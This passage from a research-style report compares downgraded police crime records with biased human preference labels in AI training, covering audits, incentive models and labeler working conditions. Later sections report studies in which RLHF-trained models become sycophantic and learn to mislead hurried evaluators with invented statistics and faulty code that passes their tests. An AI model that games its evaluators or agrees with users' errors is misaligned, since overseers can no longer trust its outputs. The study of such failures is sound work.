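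HMIC concluded that it had found "relatively little" hard evidence of manipulation, but it did find some. In one force that had made burglary and robbery a priority, an assistant chief constable had emailed all staff to say that the numbers were too high and that they should investigate first and record afterward. Some staff took this to mean that they only had to record what they thought strictly necessary. In another force, inspectors found substantial evidence that local targets affected recording, with middle managers competing over their crime figures. HMIC had reason to be uneasy about the subject, because in earlier years it had been, in its own words, a "strong promoter of the target culture".

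The pattern of missing crimes also leaves it unclear whether targets caused most of the under-recording. Burglary was the best recorded of the main crime types. If targets were the main cause, we might expect it to be among the worst, since forces often tried to reduce it. But burglary victims often need a crime record for an insurance claim, so they have a reason to insist on one. HMIC's audit is strong evidence that about a fifth of reported crime was missing, but much weaker evidence about how much of this was due to pressure from above.

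### Victim surveys as a check

A victim survey collects data on crime without going through the police. Interviewers for the Crime Survey for England and Wales ask people in about 35,000 households a year what crimes they have experienced and whether they told the police. Statisticians then compare the number of crimes that victims say they reported with the number that the police recorded, using only the types of offense that both sources count. If the police recorded every crime reported to them, the two numbers should be about equal.

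Between 1981 and 1999, the police recorded only 50 to 62% of the crimes that the survey suggested people had reported. In 2002 the forces adopted a stricter recording standard, and between 2003 and 2007 an outside body, the Audit Commission, audited them four times. The share rose above 90%. After the audits ended, it fell, reaching 71% in 2011–12 and 2012–13. It recovered to 81% in 2013–14, when Parliament and HMIC were scrutinising the figures.

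HMIC thought the end of the audits had probably contributed to the decline in recording, as performance targets took hold. The timing of the changes in recording fits the audits better than the targets. National crime-reduction targets arrived around 2002, when recording was improving, and the government dropped them in 2010, when recording was still getting worse. The timing is only suggestive, because local managers kept setting targets after that, and the stricter recording standard had come in at almost the same time as the audits.

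HMIC described the survey's 81% as consistent with its own 2014 figure of 80.5%. The two agree less closely than this suggests, because the crimes in HMIC's sample dated from November 2012 to October 2013, which covers parts of both the year when the survey's figure was 71% and the year when it was 81%. Still, the two methods have different weaknesses, and both give a shortfall of roughly a fifth to a quarter. The share of reported crime that forces record has since risen substantially, to 94.8% in 2025. HMIC's 2014 promise to examine recording every year may have helped.

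A survey cannot identify which reports are missing, so it cannot help an individual victim or show who left a crime out. The English survey also excludes businesses and crimes against children under 16 from this comparison, and its sample, though large, is too small to give figures for individual forces.

*Managing Crime Counts* (Smith and Purtell, 2006) cites a federal study that made a similar comparison for New York. The study found that reported crime and victim-survey results rose and fell together, and more closely after CompStat began in 1994. This suggests that the reported trend was real, but the comparison would not have revealed a steady rate of under-recording.

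Comparing one city with others is a rougher check. The New Orleans Office of Inspector General's *A Performance Audit of the NOPD's UCR Reporting of Robbery* (2014) says the office chose to examine robbery because the city's robbery figure was 46% lower than in 24 other cities with the highest crime rates. A
gap like that is a good reason to check the files, but it could also mean that New Orleans had fewer robberies.

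### New York's internal audits

The New York Police Department's system was more ambitious in design than that of Chicago's inspector general. Smith and Purtell, two academics who defended the system, describe how it dealt with the risks that an officer might write no report, choose the wrong category, or write an accurate report that somebody later changed.

To look for missing reports, staff of the department's Quality Assurance Division reviewed radio calls from each unit at unpredictable times. They followed the paperwork from the call to the crime report, or to the decision not to write one, and contacted the people involved. To look for wrong categories, the department sampled every type of crime in every precinct twice a year. Auditors compared the officer's first draft of a report with the final version and telephoned every fifth complainant to confirm the facts. That call could reveal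 that a laptop had been undervalued, if the auditor asked what it was worth. The division also oversampled the forms that officers used to change a report's category, and a separate Data Integrity Unit read every report of rape.

According to Smith and Purtell, the error rate had fallen to 1.8%. From January 1999 to early 2005, one audit team reviewed 233,537 reports and moved 4,608 into a more serious category and 972 into a less serious one. Smith and Purtell concluded that the public could be reasonably confident in the figures. They also saw the many upward corrections as a sign that the auditors applied the law strictly, for example by valuing stolen car headlights at the price of new ones.

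In the same data, upward corrections outnumbered downward ones by almost five to one, so precincts' errors usually made the crime look less serious. Strict auditors could produce this imbalance, but so could officers who wanted crime to look less serious. The error rate is also based on complaint reports, so it leaves out any crime for which no officer wrote one.

A small overall error rate can produce a much larger error in the figures that matter most. Suppose a city's officers file 100,000 reports, correctly recording 10,000 as serious felonies but recording another 1,500 serious felonies as something less serious. Only 1.5% of the reports are wrong, but the official count of serious felonies is 10,000 instead of 11,500, which is 13% too low.

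Smith and Purtell also tested for undervalued thefts. In the early 1970s, researchers had shown that Washington's police were valuing stolen goods below $50, the threshold at which thefts then counted in the national crime index. If New York's precincts had begun to do the same with the $1,000 threshold for grand larceny, the share of thefts recorded as grand larceny should have fallen. Over 96 months it averaged 34.7%, and only four months were unusually far from the average, about as many as chance would produce. The test can detect a change in how often precincts undervalued thefts but not a constant rate of undervaluing, which would leave the share flat. If prices rose while the threshold stayed at $1,000, the share should even have risen gradually.

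Smith and Purtell acknowledged that they interviewed senior officers and read the department's written procedures but did not watch an audit or test how the auditors drew their samples. A deputy commissioner assisted them, and they thanked the New York City Police Foundation for funding independent evaluations of the department. They also relied on an audit from 2000 in which the state comptroller's staff had planned to check 25 precincts but stopped after 17 because they had found no significant misreporting.

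The former prosecutors whom the police commissioner appointed in 2011 examined the department's audits from 2009 to 2011 and called the audit program "robust" and "professional", according to DNAinfo's *NYPD Audit Finds Thousands of Crimes Were Downgraded* (2013). But they also found that misclassification had an "appreciable effect" on some reported crime rates. Morganteen (2013) reported that more than 2,000 grand larcenies were missing from the 2009 count.

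The prosecutors found that the audits worked best against honest mistakes. According to *NYPD Downgrades Crimes Despite Its Best Efforts, Report Finds* (2013), they saw few other procedures to stop an officer from deliberately manipulating a report. Little prevented officers from refusing to take a report, or supervisors from altering the paperwork before it entered the computer. An auditor who sampled from the computer would see no sign of either. The prosecutors could not compel testimony, and they did not estimate how often anyone had manipulated reports on purpose. The "appreciable effect" they reported is therefore evidence of the damage from misclassification, whatever its cause.

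New York's audits still change the figures, but only after the department has announced them. In 2025 Police Commissioner Jessica Tisch announced that transit crime had fallen in the first half of the year. The audited figures showed a rise of about 1.5%, according to Gothamist's *Crime is mostly down in NYC but the NYPD's audited stats often change the picture*. Gothamist also found that the declines the department celebrates at its quarterly press conferences often shrink after the audit and sometimes become increases. Some of this may be innocent, since victims who come forward late also add to the count. But precinct commanders have to explain last week's burglaries, so they are judged on the early figures.

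### Washington's missing safeguards

The federal prosecutor's review of crime reports in Washington could find a theft that an officer had recorded as a lesser offense, but not a theft that nobody had recorded. In December 2025, Mayor Muriel Bowser also asked the city's inspector general to investigate the allegations. Other investigators were already examining the reports, so the inspector general examined the police department's safeguards instead.

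The D.C. Office of the Inspector General published *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* on July 28, 2026. Inspectors held 30 interviews, rode along with patrol officers, and studied the department's policies and computer permissions. They did not set out to determine whether individual records were accurate or whether the figures from 2015 to 2025 were reliable. Their findings show how easily someone could have altered a report unnoticed, but they did not measure how many people did so.

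Until about 2013 the department had a Staff Review Unit, whose examiners checked whether the category of each crime matched the officer's account. They worked outside the patrol chain of command, could send reports back, and made the final decision in disputes. The department closed the unit when it changed computer systems, and never replaced the unit. District commanders and their supervisors, who were busy and accountable for the crime figures, then became responsible for checking reports.

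In the department's current system, authorized users could change a report's category after a supervisor had approved it. The change needed no second approval, and the system did not notify the officer who had written the report. The system logged every edit, but no unit routinely read the logs. The department's risk management division had never examined the accuracy of crime reports. Employees said they had no reliable way to report wrongdoing anonymously and without fear of reprisal. Some described supervisors who influenced categories to fit the crime trends they wanted.

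The edit logs could have been a useful upstream record because they would show who changed a report after approval, and when. They could not reveal a false category that an officer entered at the start, or a crime that nobody entered.

The inspectors sampled 107 reports that supervisors had sent back between 2021 and 2025. In 66 of them, the account was blank or inadequate, or other required information was missing. Supervisors sent 13 back without explaining what to fix. These figures show careless reporting and careless feedback, but they can't be used to calculate the department's error rate, because supervisors had already rejected every report in the sample.

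A case from August 2025 shows why emergency calls matter. A police supervisor thought that three calls concerned the same event and told a dispatcher to give them a single complaint number. The dispatcher questioned this, and the calls turned out to concern three separate burglaries close together. The inspectors present it as a misunderstanding, and staff told them such cases were uncommon. But if the dispatcher had not asked, two burglaries would have been left out of the count, and a reviewer reading the one remaining report might have found nothing wrong.

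The inspector general recommended a new independent review unit that would, among other things, compare emergency calls with crime reports. The police agreed to create the unit and expected it to be fully operational by the start of 2027, but they declined to include the calls. They pointed out that operators aren't trained in the city's criminal code and don't classify calls under it, and that an officer at the scene will often reach a different conclusion from an operator after a short phone call. The inspector general replied that the comparison was meant to find calls missing from the crime reports, not such differences, and asked the police to reconsider.

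HMIC's audit largely answers the police objection. Its auditors used the operator's code only to choose which logs to examine, and then judged for themselves what the caller had described. They expected many logs to contain no crime, so they planned to examine about three logs for every two crimes they needed. The method is slow, and HMIC did not have the resources to produce a precise figure for each of 43 forces. Auditing a single force takes less work. When HMIC inspected Kent in 2013, it examined just over 300 incidents and estimated that the force was failing to record about one crime in ten, give or take five percentage points. A sample of that size could not settle a dispute over a small change in Washington's crime rate, but it could show whether a large share of reported crime was going unrecorded.

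The table sets out where each audit or comparison started and what it found.

| Design | Starting record | What it can detect | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales: audit of reported crime | Incident logs, calls and direct reports | Crimes with no record, and wrong categories | 19% of reported crimes unrecorded; 4% of recorded crimes in the wrong category |
| England and Wales: review of cancelled crimes | 3,246 cancelled records of rape, robbery and violence | Crimes that police removed without good reason | 20% of the cancellations were wrong |
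| England and Wales: victim survey | Household interviews | A national shortfall, but not individual missing reports | Police recorded 71% of comparable reported crime in 2012–13 and 81% in 2013–14 |
| Chicago: inspector general's audit | Assault-related reports | Codes that do not match the officer's account | 3.1% in the wrong category |
| Los Angeles: newspaper review | Recorded crimes | Serious crimes under minor codes | Nearly 1,200 violent crimes recorded as minor offenses in one year |
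| New York: internal audits | Complaint reports, change forms and some radio calls | Wrong categories, later changes and some missing reports | 1.8% of complaint reports wrong, with most corrections upward |
| New York: former prosecutors' review | The department's own audits, 2009–2011 | Weaknesses in the audits | An appreciable effect on some crime rates, and few controls on deliberate manipulation |
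| Washington: federal prosecutor's review | Crime reports | Wrong categories | A significant number of misclassified reports |
| Washington: inspector general's inspection | Policies, interviews and computer permissions | Missing safeguards, but not the number of false records | No independent review after 2013, and approved reports open to change without notice |

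## Why does pressure bias reports instead of only making them noisier?

In England and Wales, HMIC found that nearly all the errors in police crime records were missing crimes, and most of the corrections by New York's auditors moved reports into a more serious category. Carelessness alone would produce more balanced errors, with police recording some crimes that never happened as well as missing some that did. A reporter's incentives can explain the imbalance, and part of that explanation also applies to labelers and to the models that developers train on their ratings.

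### The price of an honest report

Economists often treat rule-breaking as a comparison of costs. Let c be what it costs an officer to record a burglary honestly, such as a worse morning for the precinct at the next CompStat meeting. Let p be the chance that somebody detects a false record, and F the penalty that follows. An officer who cares about nothing else will downgrade the burglary when

c > pF

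If c is 10 and F is 200, a 3% chance of detection makes the expected penalty 6. That is less than 10, so the officer downgrades. A 6% chance makes the expected penalty 12, so the officer records a burglary. The break-even point is 5%. If a new chief makes the meetings twice as unpleasant, c rises to 20 and the break-even point rises to 10%, so a 6% chance of detection no longer deters downgrading.

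The errors lower the crime figures because the officer gains nothing from the opposite error. Recording a trespass as a burglary risks punishment and makes the commander's figures worse. When officers are under pressure to report higher numbers, the errors should raise them instead. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, 2019) draws on testimony and press reports to describe both patterns in New York. Officers kept the numbers for serious crime low, but they also had quotas for arrests and summonses. To meet them, some falsified records or planted drugs on innocent people.

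The chance of catching a false report depends on how many reports an auditor checks and what evidence the auditor has about each. An auditor who reads 10% of reports and recognizes 30% of the false ones among them catches 3% of all false reports. If listening to the original emergency calls raises the recognition rate to 60%, the auditor catches 6% without reading more reports, and 6% is enough to deter the officer in the example. But if the auditor samples only written reports, the audit can't catch an officer who writes no report. Harsher penalties for choosing the wrong category could then encourage officers to leave incidents unrecorded.

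The penalty also depends on how clear the case is. An officer who records a violent break-in as a trespass has no excuse, but one who does so when a door was open and a television is missing could have made an honest mistake. If the penalty in the ambiguous case is 50 instead of 200, the officer will downgrade unless the chance of detection is above 20%. We should therefore expect downgrading to start with ambiguous cases, which are also the cases where an auditor will find it hardest to prove an error.

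### How a level crime rate becomes a falling one

If a city has 1,000 burglaries in each of two years, but officers record 90% of them in the first year and 75% in the second, the recorded count falls 16.7%, from 900 to 750, although residents are no safer. If the losses were random instead, with each burglary having a 10% chance of going unrecorded in both years, each count would typically differ from 900 by only about ten.

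To keep the false trend going, officers have to downgrade more burglaries every year. If burglary stays level, a commander who starts with 900 recorded burglaries and must show a 5% fall each year can record only 696 after five years and 539 after ten. Eventually officers run out of doubtful cases and have to downgrade clear ones. This would fit the New York surveys, in which officers who retired after 2001 were much more likely to know of altered reports, though the surveys cannot confirm that this was the reason.

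According to Richardson and colleagues, Los Angeles police recorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offenses between 2005 and 2012, and this concealed a 7% rise in violent crime. The total does not establish why officers misclassified the assaults.

### When software learns from police records

Some departments also feed their records into predictive policing systems, which use past crimes, arrests or emergency calls to forecast where crime will happen or who will be involved. If two districts each have 100 burglaries a month, but officers record 90 in the first and 60 in the second, software that divides patrols in proportion to recorded burglaries will send 60% of patrols to the first district and 40% to the second. After a year, the software will have 1,080 recorded burglaries from the first district and 720 from the second, so its estimate of the difference will be more precise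 but just as wrong.

Richardson and colleagues looked for American jurisdictions where something like this could have happened. They found 13 that had used or developed predictive systems while under government investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing. In nine, records from those periods were available to the software, and the evidence for the other four was inconclusive. New Orleans, for example, used software from the data company Palantir that drew on emergency calls, police reports and officers' notes on people they had stopped. The Justice Department had criticized the city's police data, but Richardson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had cleaned the data before the software used them.

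One vendor, PredPol, said it removed officer bias by leaving out drug offenses and traffic citations and using only the type, place and time of other crimes. This would not correct for downgrading, because officers also decide whether to record a break-in as burglary or trespass. Los Angeles had already begun working with PredPol when the misclassified assaults became public in 2015, though there is no evidence that those records went into the system.

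The study establishes a risk but does not measure the error in any forecast. Most of the misconduct it covers is biased stops and arrests, which add records about some neighborhoods and can send police back to them repeatedly. Downgrading instead removes records, which probably leads to too little policing. Richardson and colleagues mention this outcome in a footnote and consider it the less serious civil rights problem.

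### Why paying for speed reduces care

A timer gives a labeler no reason to prefer answer A to answer B. Its first effect is on how the labeler divides their attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, built a model of workers who have several things to do when the employer can measure some of them better than others. Applied to a labeler, it has two kinds of effort: t₁ goes into volume and t₂ into care. The employer sees a noisy measure of each, x₁ and x₂, and pays

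wage = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + β

Here β is fixed pay and each α is the reward for one measured unit. The worker chooses the efforts that maximize expected pay minus the personal cost of working. In the version that Holmstrom and Milgrom use most, this cost depends only on total effort, t₁ + t₂, so an hour of careful reading is as tiring as an hour of clicking. If the employer can count items but cannot measure care, α₂ is zero. Only time spent on volume then raises pay, so the worker shifts effort from care to volume.

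A labeler who needs six minutes to read two long answers properly finishes ten comparisons an hour, while one who skims them in two minutes finishes 30. At 50 cents a comparison, the careful labeler earns $10 an hour less.

Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when the employer can measure output well and workers respond strongly to incentives, because such a wage gives workers no reason to neglect whatever the employer cannot measure. Their leading example was a proposal to pay teachers according to students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and writing. Some teachers might also tamper with the measure itself. In 1989 a teacher in South Carolina gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

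They also considered splitting the work, with easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. By this reasoning, a labeling company could pay by the item for quick yes-or-no checks and by the hour for long comparisons. It could also hide gold questions among the tasks, which gives workers a little more reason to be careful, at least on the kinds of question that have a known answer.

This explains why labelers take less care under throughput pressure. Whether the resulting mistakes are biased, and in which direction, depends on what labelers do instead of reading.

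### Random flips and shared shortcuts

The Bradley–Terry formula also works in reverse. If P is the probability that a labeler prefers the first of two answers, the gap between their scores is

gap = ln(P / (1 − P))

Say that careful labelers would prefer the better of two answers 80% of the time. The better answer then leads by 1.39 points. Now let tired labelers press the wrong button on a share e of comparisons, regardless of what the answers contain. The better answer wins when a labeler prefers it and presses the right button, or prefers the other one and presses the wrong button:

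(1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = (1 − 2e)P + e

When e is 0.2, the recorded preference falls from 80% to 68% and the better answer's lead shrinks to 0.75 points. The better answer stays ahead for any e below one half.

Rushed labelers might instead stop reading on a share k of comparisons and pick whichever answer is longer. If the worse answer is longer, the better answer can win only on the comparisons that labelers read, so its share is (1 − k)P. With k at 0.4, this is 48%. The lead falls to −0.08, so the reward model will score the worse answer higher. A smaller k can reverse the ranking when careful labelers are more evenly split. If they would prefer the better answer 60% of the time, taking the shortcut on 17% of comparisons is enough.

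When the better answer is the longer one, the same shortcut raises its share to 88%. If each case arises half the time, the labels favor the better answer in 68% of comparisons overall, the same as with the random flips. An auditor who checked only that percentage could not tell the two sets of labels apart.

A company might hope to fix either problem by asking more labelers. The table gives the chance that a majority picks the better answer, assuming labelers err independently.

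| Labelers voting on one pair | 20% of choices flipped at random | 40% of choices go to the longer, worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 48% |
| 9 | 87% | 45% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 34% |
| 1,001 | Over 99.9% | 10% |

More labelers cure the random flips. With the shortcut, they make the wrong result nearly certain.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, put this more generally. If a share f of labels comes from people whose working conditions shift their preference by δ, the average preference moves by f × δ, however many labels the company collects. They write about distress from reading disturbing material rather than timers, and they present the effect as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured. They also note that labelers with the same employer and the same tasks may err together. In their example, 1,000 labelers in groups of 200, with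 a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent people. The correlation does not cause the bias, but a company that ignored it would be far too confident in its averages.

### From biased labels to biased answers

A reward model learns which features predict the labelers' choices across all the pairs. In the example, the better answer leads by 1.99 points when it is longer and trails by 0.08 when it is shorter. To fit both cases, the model gives 0.96 points for quality and 1.04 for length, so it weights length slightly more than quality. It will also apply the length bonus to answers that no labeler saw.

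The final stage of training can enlarge a small bias. The amount depends on λ, the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting point. In the ideal case, a change in the gap between two answers' scores multiplies their relative odds by exp(change / λ). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that labels which move a preference from 50% to 53% add 0.12 points to the gap. With λ at 0.1, this multiplies the favored answer's odds by about 3.3.

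Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested this kind of amplification on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of questions.

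They then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased agreement on questions where the reward model scored agreeing replies higher, and reduced it on the others.

They also proved when labelers' choices will create such a bias, assuming the Bradley–Terry formula fits those choices. The bias depends on the average of ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that labelers prefer the agreeing response, rather than on how often agreement wins. If labelers favor agreement by 55% to 45% on nine pairs and reject it by 90% to 10% on a tenth, the reward model will on average favor correction. A strong preference on one pair can therefore outweigh weak preferences on many others, and hurried labelers seem less likely to express strong preferences.

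Even without time pressure, a labeler may prefer a reply that agrees with the user because it feels supportive or because the labeler shares the user's mistake. So a biased reward model is not in itself evidence that labelers were rushed.

### Experiments with deliberately damaged labels

Researchers can test the difference between random and systematic error by deliberately corrupting a set of labels. Several have done this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) compares DPO-trained models with the model they started from. In one test, the trained model beat the starting model in 85.4% of comparisons when trained on the original labels, and in 69.8% when 40% of the labels were randomly flipped. In the worst case it still won 54.5%.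 Random error weakened the training without reversing it, as the formula predicts.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random and systematic label errors. They trained a small model on Anthropic's public preference data and measured how often it favored the answer that people had preferred. With the original labels, DPO reached 63.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Random flips of 40% lowered this to 57.0%. Flipping labels to favor shorter answers lowered it to 51.7% at a flip rate of only 10%. Higher rates of these length-based flips did not make DPO steadily worse, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but at every rate they did more harm than random flips.

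A variant called Dr.DPO, designed to withstand bad labels, did better with 10% of labels flipped by length, reaching 62.1%. With 40% flipped by length, it fell to 44.9%, which is worse than guessing, but with 40% flipped at random it reached 58.8%. One plausible reason is that such methods give less weight to labels that don't fit the general pattern. When the errors form a pattern of their own, the correct labels may be the ones that stand out.

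Mathematical corrections have a similar weakness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one for labels that are flipped at random. Such flips shrink a measured preference by a factor of 1 − 2e, where e is the chance that a label is flipped, so the correction divides by that factor. It works only if the developer knows e and every label is equally likely to be wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that real errors are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts. It estimates error rates of 1.4% to 47.8% in public datasets. The estimate for Anthropic's data is 39%, close to the rate at which Anthropic's labelers disagreed with one another, so it may include much honest disagreement.

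Even studies that simulate tired labelers can miss shortcuts that always favor the same kind of answer. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), for example, represents fatigue by replacing some labels with random ones. It also tests a "systematic shift" in how strongly labelers prefer an answer, but the shift is as likely to go up as down.

### Is there a length bias in real preference data?

Labelers tend to choose longer answers, but the tendency is much weaker in ordinary data than the example assumed. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones and called the bias "consistent but modest". The 40% shortcut is therefore an illustration, not an estimate. Even a modest bias can matter, since RLHF dramatically amplified a slight skew toward length in earlier research cited by *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026).

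It is also unclear how much of the skew to remove, because a longer answer is sometimes better. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods that reduced the link between length and reward also made the reward model less accurate overall. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

Developers can also overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found a length-related bias in every reward model it tested, but several of the newer ones penalized long answers. Someone who examined only the finished reward model could easily misjudge what its labelers had preferred.

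### Training against what people fail to check

So far the error rates have been fixed, but training can raise them by making models give more of the answers that people misjudge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models that are tiny by today's standards. The models answered questions about long passages or wrote short programs, and people had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

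After RLHF, people approved of the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more correct. On questions that the question-answering model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one training method and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. For programs, that share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. After training, some of the arguments for answers contained invented statistics, and faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators thought to write.

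The people with time limits only judged the finished models, so the results don't prove that hurried labelers teach models to deceive. One of the question-answering reward models learned from people who had no time limit, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare two models. For programs, Wen and colleagues rewarded passing the two simplest tests available, because their evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program.

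The evaluators were also making an effort. Those who judged answers earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used their full three minutes on answers from both before and after RLHF. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for being correct, its mistakes misled people far less often, which suggests that the training signal was at fault. Every group in the main experiment had a time limit, so the experiment can't show how much the limit contributed. A labeler with less time can presumably check less, which would leave more kinds of error for training to exploit, but this is an inference.

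### Reporters who do not calculate

The rule c > pF describes someone who cares only about consequences for themselves. Many officers and labelers want to do the job properly. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that if worker and employer have the same objective, the employer needs no incentive pay at all. A simple way to allow for professional pride is to add the discomfort of writing something false, m:

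c > pF + m

If m is 5, a 3% chance of detection is enough to keep the officer in the first example honest, because 6 + 5 is more than 10. This could explain why some people report accurately where audits are weak. But professional norms don't always favor accuracy. Some of the retired New York commanders who knew of altered reports apparently saw little wrong with them, and m is zero for an officer who thinks a downgrade is reasonable.

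HMIC found that other reporters make no calculation because they don't know the rules. Throughput pressure on police skews errors toward missing reports, because skipping a report saves time.

The most doubtful assumption about labelers is that they all take the same shortcut when they hurry. If half of the hurried choices in the earlier example went to the longer answer and half to the shorter one, the better answer would win 68% of the time, the same as with random flips, and adding labelers would solve the problem. How much haste harms a reward model therefore depends on both how many labelers rush and whether they take the same shortcut.

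## What do time limits and quotas do to labelers' ratings?

Most of what the public knows about labelers' time limits comes from labelers themselves and from documents obtained by journalists. These accounts make it plausible that many labelers rush. Whether they make the same mistakes when they rush is a separate question, and most of the relevant experiments used other people or other tasks.

### From the queue to the quality label

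The big AI developers buy much of their labeling from contractors, which may in turn hire through staffing firms. GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary, supplies raters to Google, and at least seven other firms employ some of the people who do the work. These details come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company.

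Labelers usually get their tasks from an online queue, which is often empty. Two-thirds of respondents to the union's survey spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. A labeler who worked the survey's median of 29 paid hours at the median rate of $15, and waited another eight hours without pay, would make $435 for 37 hours, or less than $12 an hour. Unpaid waiting gives labelers a reason to accept any task that appears, including one they don't understand.

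A task may come with an average estimated time, or AET, and the labeler checks what there is time to check before submitting a rating. In 2023, Google's contract raters had as little as three minutes to audit an answer, according to documents seen by Bloomberg and described in OSNews' *Google’s AI chatbot is trained by humans who say they’re overworked*. Reading two 400-word answers once takes three minutes and 20 seconds at 240 words a minute, a normal reading speed.

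Google did not expect all raters of Bard, its chatbot at the time, to check answers thoroughly. Guidelines quoted in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* instructed some to rely on what they already knew or a quick web search, adding, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In one training example, raters had to judge Bard's advice on doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

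An AET can be a correct average and still leave too little time for many tasks. If half the tasks need three minutes and half need seven, the average is five, and a labeler who must finish every task in five minutes has to rush the longer half. The longer tasks are probably the complex prompts, where labelers already make more mistakes.

After a labeler submits a rating, a reviewer may approve or reject it, and the company keeps a record of how good each labeler seems to be. Scale AI, a large labeling company, had spreadsheets that marked contractors as "high quality," "low quality" or "cheating," according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Other files named contractors whom the company had "mistakenly banned," so even honest labelers have to worry about looking careless.

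### What labelers and their employers say

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. More than half of those who had an AET (the time allotted for a task) felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. 87% of respondents said they regularly got tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for.

TechEquity and AWU-CWA tried out the questionnaire for their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* on union members, then posted it on social media and circulated it through workers' networks. Participation was voluntary, and on the opening page the groups told readers that the results would support organizations "working to build worker power". People with a grievance and people who already knew the union were probably more likely to respond. The survey also excluded anyone who had not done AI rating or data work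 in the previous six months, so it missed people who had lost a project earlier and never found another.

The respondents worked for 28 contractors and platforms, so the complaints are not about a single bad employer. But the 160 respondents are a small part of the workforce. Google alone may rely on as many as 12,000 AI contract workers, according to one estimate in The Nation (2025). The respondents also included content moderators and people who rate search results, whose work differs from comparing chatbot answers. Like the surveys of retired New York officers, this survey is useful evidence of how the pressure works, but it cannot show how many records are wrong.

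Google's raters have given similar accounts to journalists. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army* reports that one rater told the Guardian she was pressured to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Others described tight deadlines and guidelines that kept changing.

Raters also lost the option to skip questions they could not judge. GlobalLogic had instructed them to skip a prompt if they lacked the necessary expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. In late 2024, new instructions barred them from skipping such prompts and required them to rate the parts they understood and note what they did not know, according to Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. These notes cannot protect the data if nobody reads them before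 counting the ratings.

Google gave much the same reply both times, that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms or models but help it measure how well its systems work. Ratings used this way are oversight data even if no model trains on them. If hurried raters overlook false statements, Google will think its model is more accurate than it is.

The most serious allegations about quality concern Scale AI. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes a June 2025 article in the magazine Inc. about internal documents from a program that was supposed to provide experts to train Google's AI. According to the documents, contributors flooded the program with "spam" between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and machine-written explanations. Former contractors said that many spammers still got paid, and that some whom Scale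 had caught came back by hiding their location. A former manager recalled that another team at Scale had once "dumped 800 spammers" on the manager's team.

Scale replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that its safeguards detected and removed spam before anything went to customers. The documents, as Landymore describes them, cover what contributors submitted, so they do not establish how much spam reached Google. They also contain no sign that time limits caused the spam. Contributors could earn money for nonsense, ran little risk of detection and lost little if Scale caught them, and longer deadlines would not have changed those incentives.

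### Three ways to choose the wrong answer

Suppose two chatbot answers give different doses of lisinopril, and only Answer A is right. Answer B is longer and cites three medical journals, none of which supports it.

A careless labeler picks answer B without reading either answer, and would have picked A on another day. A labeler who relies on surface cues picks B because it is long and has citations, and such answers are usually better. Another labeler suspects that A is right but remembers that the reviewer tends to favor citations, and picks B to protect their quality score.

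All three errors leave the same record, a click on B, but they need different remedies. Collecting more labels helps against careless clicks if they are split evenly between A and B, but not against the other two errors if many labelers make them. Extra time may let a labeler who relied on the citations look them up, but it doesn't help when a labeler chose B despite suspecting that A was right.

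### What people skip when time is short

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, tested how a time limit affects people who have to weigh evidence. Their 393 participants, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, played city council members rather than working as labelers. In the scenario, a company had contaminated the water supply and was offering a settlement. Participants read up to seven documents, including a leaked cost estimate, a campaign pamphlet and an interview with the company's founder, and wrote an essay defending their decision.

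Zhi and colleagues gave about half of the participants ten minutes and the rest 30 minutes. People in a pilot without a time limit had taken 20 minutes on average. The researchers also varied whether and when participants could ask a chatbot about the documents. Everyone received the same hourly pay, so pay cannot explain the differences. The table compares participants who had no chatbot with those who had one throughout.

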